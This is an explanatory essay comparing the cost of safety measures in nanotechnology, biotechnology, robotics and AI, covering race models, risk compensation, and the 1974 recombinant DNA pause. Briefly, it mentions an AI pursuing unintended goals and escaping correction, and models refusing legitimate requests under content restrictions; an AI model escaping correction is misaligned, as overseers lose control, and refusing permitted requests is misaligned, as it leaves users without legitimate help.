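# Safety and capability in nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and AI: what safety measures cost, and what the four technologies can learn from one another

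## Four technologies and the question of what safety costs them

Making a powerful technology safer takes time and money, and sometimes makes the technology less effective. People working in nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how much time and money it takes and whether it delays the technology.

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Some materials are stronger, conduct heat better or react more readily at that scale than in bulk, according to the US government's page *About Nanotechnology*. The field became notorious for a hypothetical harm, in which a tiny machine copies itself without limit and crowds out or consumes the living world.

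Biotechnology uses living organisms and their molecules as tools, most powerfully by altering genes. It has already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. The fear is that a pathogen, released on purpose or by accident, could spread like a natural plague and kill more people than one.

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. The everyday danger is that a robot will injure someone standing too close. The larger fear, that machines will outcompete humanity, is about the AI that controls them.

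AI is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise need a human mind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) defines the catastrophe to avoid as an irreversible loss of human control, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend and is capable enough to escape correction.

### Joy's case for giving some technologies up

The grouping owes much to an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He used "robotics" mainly to mean machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by 2030, so much of what he wrote about robotics now belongs to the debate about AI.

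Joy contrasted the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. The new technologies would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, and a small group or a single person could have that knowledge. Joy added that engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and robots can all copy themselves, so a single escaped replicator could become very many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Companies were also doing most of the development, for profit and under competitive pressure to continue.

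Joy did not expect defences to keep up. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and he thought shields against engineered organisms and robots were no better. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant that people would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. As precedents, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

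The precedent supports Joy's case less than he wanted, and he partly conceded this. Biological weapons were a military product with no civilian market. The technologies he feared have commercial and military uses that are hard to separate, so inspectors would have to enter ordinary companies and laboratories "on an unprecedented scale", which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. His timetable has also held up only in part. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects one molecule at a time, was quite likely within twenty years, but they remain a proposal.

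### The replies of More and Kurzweil

The philosopher Max More replied in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and might gain everything. By the same logic, giving up a technology is rational if we lose little by it and it sharply lowers the chance of extinction. More rejected both premises. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because only the responsible would disarm. He also thought the loss would be large, because billions of people suffered from illnesses that the same technologies might cure. He wanted open societies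 to develop the technologies faster and to concentrate on protection against their destructive uses.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in October. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but thought the remedy was too broad. He considered renouncing all technology neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was "untenable", in his view, because many separate projects arrive at nanotechnology by making things smaller, and there is no single programme to cancel. He argued that a ban would also drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

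Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that nanotechnologists not build any machine that could replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would ban machines that carry their own copying instructions, so that each would have to download them from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defences designed for each technology and computer-assisted surveillance.

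He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work, and put the damage they do at well under a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit that people get from computers and networks. He granted that these viruses seldom kill anyone, but he expected a far more vigorous response to replicators that could kill people. This is the weakest part of his reply, because defences against computer viruses improve as defenders learn from each outbreak, which nearly everyone survives. A vigorous response to an engineered plague may come after the deaths it was supposed to prevent.

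The three men disagreed less than their tone suggests. More also saw a place for voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment where a safer path exists. They differed over how much to give up, which depends on what is lost by giving it up and how much danger that removes. The question is still being discussed. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) treats the supply of sufficient safety as a recurring challenge across genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, among other fields.

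### Terms for costs and dangers

Capability means what a technology can do, or how well its developer can compete with it. A faster robot arm is a gain in capability. A safety measure is any spending, design choice, rule or pause meant to reduce harm, such as a fence around that arm. The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a technology safer, including the production lost if the arm has to stop whenever somebody opens the fence's gate. In AI it is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system, roughly one that does what its developers intend, over an unaligned one.

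A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge or tools serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as nuclear physics serves power stations and bombs.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals Gan studies, offers 1 percent a month as an example of a cap on the existential risk that each frontier AI company may impose. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. The cap is at least 100,000 times that rate.

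State risk accumulates for as long as a given level of technology exists. Every year in which many laboratories are able to engineer pathogens is another year in which one of them might release one. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, whatever time the developers spend there. Joy supplies a clear case in the first atomic test, in 1945. Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the physicists ran that risk once, at the moment of detonation. (Teller later dismissed the possibility altogether.)

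The value of going slowly depends heavily on which kind of risk dominates. As an invented example, suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and a single step adds 0.05. A developer who takes twelve months to reach the new technology faces a total hazard of 0.17, or a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. One who takes twenty-four months faces 0.29, or 25 percent, because the extra year adds state hazard without making the step any safer. Using that year to lower either hazard would have helped, but, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Safety measures can also lose part of their effect to risk compensation, when people take more risk because each risky act has become less dangerous.

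### Three relations between safety and capability

Safety work often uses resources that could have gone to capability, though talk of a tax wrongly suggests that it always does. An AI company has a limited supply of specialised chips, and a chip used for safety research is not available to serve customers or train stronger models. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety.

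The same competition can occur inside a single model. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training in reasoning made the models better at reasoning but less safe. Subsequent safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability.

Safety training need not weaken a model's reasoning, however. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as max(0, J₀ − J₁), where J₀ and J₁ are a model's average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after safety training. Training makes many small changes to a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. When a change for safety partly opposes the one for reasoning, the method subtracts the opposing part and applies the rest. In models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, safety improved and general reasoning did not suffer. The mathematical guarantee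 that reasoning is preserved is only approximate and covers only the reasoning that developers measure. The method also needs a preparatory round of training and a second model to grade the answers, so part of the tax presumably remains as a higher development cost.

Elsewhere safety is part of what makes a product usable. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, considers safety one dimension of progress, like speed or cost. In The Roots of Progress' *A conversation about progress and safety*, he describes it as a goal that people achieve through applied intelligence, as they did with food, shelter and transport. He cites the operating procedures that made flying safe. An airline that dropped those procedures would save money at first but would then lose its passengers.

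In AI, human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to a GPT-3 model that lacked this training and was more than a hundred times its size. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described this result in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* around the end of 2022 and called it a negative tax. He also noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

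Crawford's view fits best where the buyer is also the person at risk. Passengers pay for safe aircraft because they fly in them. But people who buy a laboratory's results aren't paying to protect the neighbours an escaped virus would infect, so the developer has much less commercial reason to treat safety as part of quality.

Finally, safety sometimes requires giving up a capability altogether. Joy calls this relinquishment, and it applies where no fence or training can separate the useful from the dangerous. Crawford is open to it in particular cases. He calls monitoring wastewater for new pathogens a clear win, but thinks gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, may be a clear loss. LessWrong calls the extreme case, in which aligning a system means losing all of its performance, Max Tax. Relinquishment always imposes this maximum tax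 on the capability given up, though the surrounding field may lose little. A nanotechnologist who forgoes machines that replicate in the wild, for example, can still do nearly everything else.

### Four ways to measure "slowed"

Safety measures can cause a technology to lose time, money, performance or whole projects, and these losses need to be counted separately. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* lists all four for AI: precautions may delay a system, raise its cost, worsen its performance or lead its developers not to build it. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety proposals similarly, by whether a developer who adopts them can still compete on date, cost and performance.

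Delay is the easiest cost to picture. Biologists halted certain genetic experiments in the 1970s and met about eight months later at Asilomar, California, to settle safety procedures. In AI, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that the training that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike estimated that this training cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, which he described as a rough guess.

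Lost performance can show up as a lower test score, but Leike also suggests expressing it in money by counting the extra computing power a safer model needs to regain the old score. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one to reach that score, the tax is 100 percent.

A single measure can appear in more than one account. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company spends its first 7.5 months on safety research alone, then reaches every later milestone 7.5 months late. Its customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' service. A rival government would care about the delay, and a customer about the lost value. Both figures come from a model based on forecasters' judgements, so their exact size matters less than how different they look.

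The loss from projects that are never done is the hardest to estimate. Launch dates and budgets are recorded, but valuing an experiment that nobody ran requires guessing what it would have found. More's objection to Joy was largely about this kind of loss, the cures that nobody would develop.

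## Race models: when safety slows a developer and when it fails to reduce risk

A developer without rivals can accept the delay that safety measures cause, but one in a race may lose to a developer who skipped them, and everyone's safety then depends on the winner. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of such races, mostly with AI in mind. In these models, competition tends to reduce safety, but the results differ on practical questions, such as whether rivals should know how far each has got and whether it is good or bad for the one behind to catch up.

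### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

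A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − 0.3, so racing gives it a payoff of at most s − 0.3. Holding back gives it s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. This is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds times what that success is worth to a rival. Racing pays better whenever s is above 0.3/e, so the leader goes no higher than that. The follower never builds anything, but its ability to cut corners makes the leader less safe. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses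 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 percent. Doubling the lead while enmity stayed at 1 would have the same effect.

In this model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ, and a larger µ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance of disaster is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everyone knows everything, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With a µ of 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

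The result about knowledge depends on each team choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both face a hazard that grows with the excess. When the danger is low, the firms race forever. When it is high, they cannot keep racing forever. At intermediate levels, they may either race or pace themselves. Secrecy is harmful in this model because pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time. The likely reason is that a firm cannot respond to a breach it has not seen.

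*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work with an intermediate result: revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The case for openness looks stronger for AI companies than the one-shot model suggests, because they compete over years and can respond to one another.

### Why a safety discovery may not make anyone safer

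Suppose every AI developer learns of an easier way to make AI safer. The safety tax falls, but risk may not, according to the safety-performance tradeoff model developed by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains the model with a curve that shows the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. The discovery moves the curve outwards, so developers who kept their performance unchanged would be safer. But they can also practise risk compensation, which means staying at the old level of safety and using the improvement to increase performance, and a developer with rivals has good reason to do so.

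The discovery does reduce risk once developers reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Reckless developers are already at this boundary, so a small safety discovery helps most when companies are careless. Companies that care somewhat about safety have been holding performance back, and the discovery gives them a reason to increase it. In that case, only the largest safety improvements are sure to reduce risk.

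Total risk can even rise above its old level. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. A partial loss of the benefit is more likely.

Risk compensation can occur without competition, though competition makes it worse. *Notes on risk compensation* examines a single developer who weighs the benefit of a technology against the chance that it kills everyone. As an illustration, let C be the developer's chosen capability, S the amount of safety work done by others, and e^(−C/S) the chance of survival. If the developer values life without the technology at 1, its expected payoff is (C + 1) × e^(−C/S), which is highest when C = S − 1. In this example, safety work raises the risk by making the technology worth building. With S at 1, the developer builds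 nothing and nobody is in danger. With S at 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent. With S at 4, it chooses 3, and the chance is 53 percent.

Aviation followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. Once flying was common, however, further safety work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. Airlines had little reason to respond by flying more recklessly, because passengers would gain little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes. Drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, have a stronger reason to take more risk when their cars become safer, since a little more speed can win the race. The evidence for a large compensation effect is especially strong there.

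My numerical example would be misleading for aviation because it puts no upper limit on useful capability. It is unclear whether AI is more like aviation or stock-car racing. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training with human feedback, which made models more reliable, may also have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible, but the essay contains no measurement of the effect.

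### The rival who is almost level

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower only threatens to cut corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state would actually deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivalry is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is intense and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it is willing to deploy an unsafe version to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

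Helping a rival catch up could therefore reduce risk in Stafford and colleagues' model but increase it in Armstrong and colleagues'. In the two-team example above, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the more capable team always wins and deploys, so the risk depends only on the leader's precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a desperate competitor in second place can also be the one that deploys. A government deciding whether to share technology with a competitor would have to judge which danger is greater, and neither model can show that for a particular pair of countries.

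Stafford and colleagues also find that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. The danger had been deterring competitors from deploying them, just as it kept people off the early aeroplanes.

### Computing prices and subsidies

Governments might also influence a race through the price of what developers buy. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, X_p and X_s, as follows:

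p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast the returns grow. The parameter θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

More expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent, because the added performance raises risk more than the added safety spending lowers it. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. A tax on chips would therefore reduce risk in the first case and increase it in the second. Nobody can determine θ from a company's accounts, which limits how useful the result is for policy.

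A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can win while still being careful. This holds only if the reward for winning is fixed, since a developer who values capability for its own sake will keep spending on it. A smaller subsidy often reduces safety when it goes to a developer who is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals, because the rivals take less care in order to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

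### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

For an estimate of the delay in months, there is a second paper by the economist Li Gan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three companies from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate at any moment is

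λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk at the current capability, k × v is the transition risk from advancing at speed v, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the standard rate, 5 percent of computing power, multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36. Slower development gives this knowledge time to build up, which can outweigh the extra months of state risk.

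Cutting research delays arrival less than one might expect. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its pace. If full speed means spending half of the computing power on capability research and arriving after 18 months, then a company that spends a share x arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

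Halving the share to 0.25 makes the square root 1.414. The last bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research effort adds only about four months, because the slower company reaches the later stages with more chips.

A company in the race chooses its research share for its own benefit. Under a common rule, all three use whatever single share maximises their joint value. Gan's results are:

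| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a halt in capability research, because the companies would wait more than four extra years while their safety knowledge grew. A rule that added only one year would leave the chance of catastrophe near one half.

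The companies race because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, while it keeps the benefit of arriving early and a better chance of the commercial prize. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed, and that in large enough markets, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though its expected value is negative.

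#### One company's restraint

If one of Gan's three companies adopts the 0.06 percent share alone, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this shortfall is arithmetic, since the restrained company was responsible for only a third of the hazard. Had its rivals not reacted at all, the chance would have been about 61 percent, so their reaction helps a little. (With a smaller prize, they might speed up instead.)

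In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The restrained company would finish about four years after the others, so its chance of winning would fall from one third to about 1 percent. In the model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

#### What extra safety research buys

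Risk compensation appears here too. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing companies would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same safety spending under a common rule. If safety research instead became a quarter more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but the companies would speed up and bring it back to 66, losing about a quarter of the gain. By this reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, could lower risk without slowing the race.

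#### How far to trust the numbers

All of these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research, and set the importance of a head start to produce that share. The model therefore takes the 18 months as an assumption and produces the 69 months as a result.

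For some inputs, no value for a head start reproduces the assumed behaviour. The fit fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, or if state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the hazard. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe would still be above about 49 percent after a twelve-month pause for safety research. The companies can still race when the fit fails, and they race even harder if a head start keeps its original value and the full-speed period is 9 or 12 months.

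The model also does not fit when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those answers do not assume full-speed development, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent. That is still a large improvement, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

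Everything rests on safety research being productive. If it taught the companies nothing, even the common rule would not slow them down.

### People playing the race

These models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by pairing participants recruited online and asking each to act as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

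Unsafe choices increased the risk that the winner, or either player in a tie, would lose everything. The maximum risk, reached only by choosing Unsafe in every round, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe with a maximum risk of 60 percent, they could expect only 27 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win outright and could expect 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

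The results supported neither of the hypotheses registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by more than 80 percent. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). A lead did not have the same restraining effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

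These patterns emerged after the planned tests had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. They do not show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in the AI models hurts everybody. Still, imitation fits the idea that firms respond to one another's conduct, and it suggests that seeing a rival behave safely may matter as much as the size of the danger.

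AI models are not yet a good substitute for human players in such tests. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven models. A model that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff, and changing the format of its answers could alter its later choices.

### What carries over to the other technologies

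Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their model applies to other races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. Biotechnology has such races, for patents and for scientific credit. But the model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, and a pathogen can escape from any laboratory, including one that finished last. One version of Jensen and colleagues' model fits better, because it gives each developer an independent chance of causing a disaster. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic release, the chance of at least one release is about 10 percent with ten laboratories and about 63 percent with a hundred. The number of laboratories then matters more than who is ahead, and one laboratory's restraint removes its own share of the danger even if no other follows.

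Openness also works differently in biology. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But publishing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous would also make it available to people outside the race who may want to cause harm, a group the model does not include.

It is hard to identify a single race in nanotechnology. Kurzweil points out that many separate projects are making things smaller, which implies many contests with modest prizes. A contest to build the first molecular assembler would fit the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' model much better, because a single winner might gain an enormous advantage and a single failure could spread. Nobody knows how near any team is to building one. In that model, this ignorance makes teams more careful, so a breakthrough that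 revealed who was ahead could make them less careful.

The biggest difference between robots and the race models is who gets hurt. A robot accident usually injures people nearby and leaves rival manufacturers unharmed, so there is no shared catastrophe to discourage everyone from racing. Buyers provide some of the pressure for safety instead. Jensen and colleagues say the safety tax may be small or even negative for driverless cars, since few people would buy an unsafe one. They add that a manufacturer still faces a tax when it decides where the car may drive itself. Allowing it on city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful but harder to keep safe, and a manufacturer might well use a safety improvement to allow this wider use. Extra speed is less useful for a factory robot that already moves as fast as its production line needs, so better sensors on it are more likely to reduce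 injuries.

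## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and the rules that followed

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain genetic experiments. The experiments had not hurt anyone, and several laboratories were eager to do them. Scientists complied, although in a simple race model such a request should fail because whoever ignores it gains a lead. The fiercest competition came later, under government rules that slowed some competitors much more than others.

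Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), describes the usual procedure. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, cuts up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog, and mixes the two. Some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. This piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, but it can be enough to make the bacterium produce an animal protein.

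### The fear behind the Berg letter

The alarm over recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how she described the plan to her instructor, Robert Pollack, at a summer course. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread through the population. He urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

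Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Their success suggested that bacteria could make medically useful proteins, but also that researchers could move dangerous genes between species just as easily.

Berg's committee made its request in a letter to scientific journals, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments with other animal DNA. Its signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments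 might never be done.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the 1974 pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it despite many protests. Fear probably helped, since the researchers themselves were the people most likely to catch an engineered infection. The signatories also included Cohen and Boyer, two of the scientists with the most to gain from continuing.

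### Matching the laboratory to the risk

About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions would be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

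The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which took effect in June 1976. Researchers funded by NIH had to follow them, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledges that the rules were stricter than the Asilomar participants had proposed.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory resembled an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered before leaving.

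Biological containment, the newer idea, meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The EK1 level required K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a version so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

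The rules required a particular combination of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment. The Asilomar participants had expected that a safer host bacterium could partly substitute for a more elaborate laboratory. The burden of the safety rules on an experiment therefore depended on how soon someone could produce a suitable bacterium.

Scientists at Asilomar expected weakened strains "in the near future", but making one took longer than that phrase suggests. Designers could make the bacteria dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut. The best-known result was χ1776, from the laboratory of the microbiologist Roy Curtiss. The patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same* derives from an application filed on 27 September 1976, so the strain existed no later than 19 months after Asilomar.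 Researchers later tried to establish it in the guts of germ-free rats and mice, which have no resident bacteria to compete with it, and failed every time.

Having the strain was not enough, because NIH's advisory committee first had to examine data on its survival. Plasmids needed approval and certification too.

### How long the experiments waited

The pause lasted seven months if one counts from the letter to Asilomar, or 23 months if one counts to the NIH guidelines. The letter named only two kinds of experiment, and the Asilomar statement offered scientists provisional rules to follow until their governments wrote better ones, so Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, overstates the pause by calling it a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But permission to proceed in February 1975 was of little use to scientists whose experiments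 required a weakened host until that host became available.

During the pause, groups at Harvard and at Cambridge University in England found ways to read the sequence of a piece of DNA, and the Harvard method cut the time required to about a tenth. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Har Gobind Khorana's group completed an artificial gene after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers. These advances later made recombinant experiments much faster, but they do not cancel out the delay the pause caused, since some of them would have come anyway.

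Some laboratories had to wait again in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

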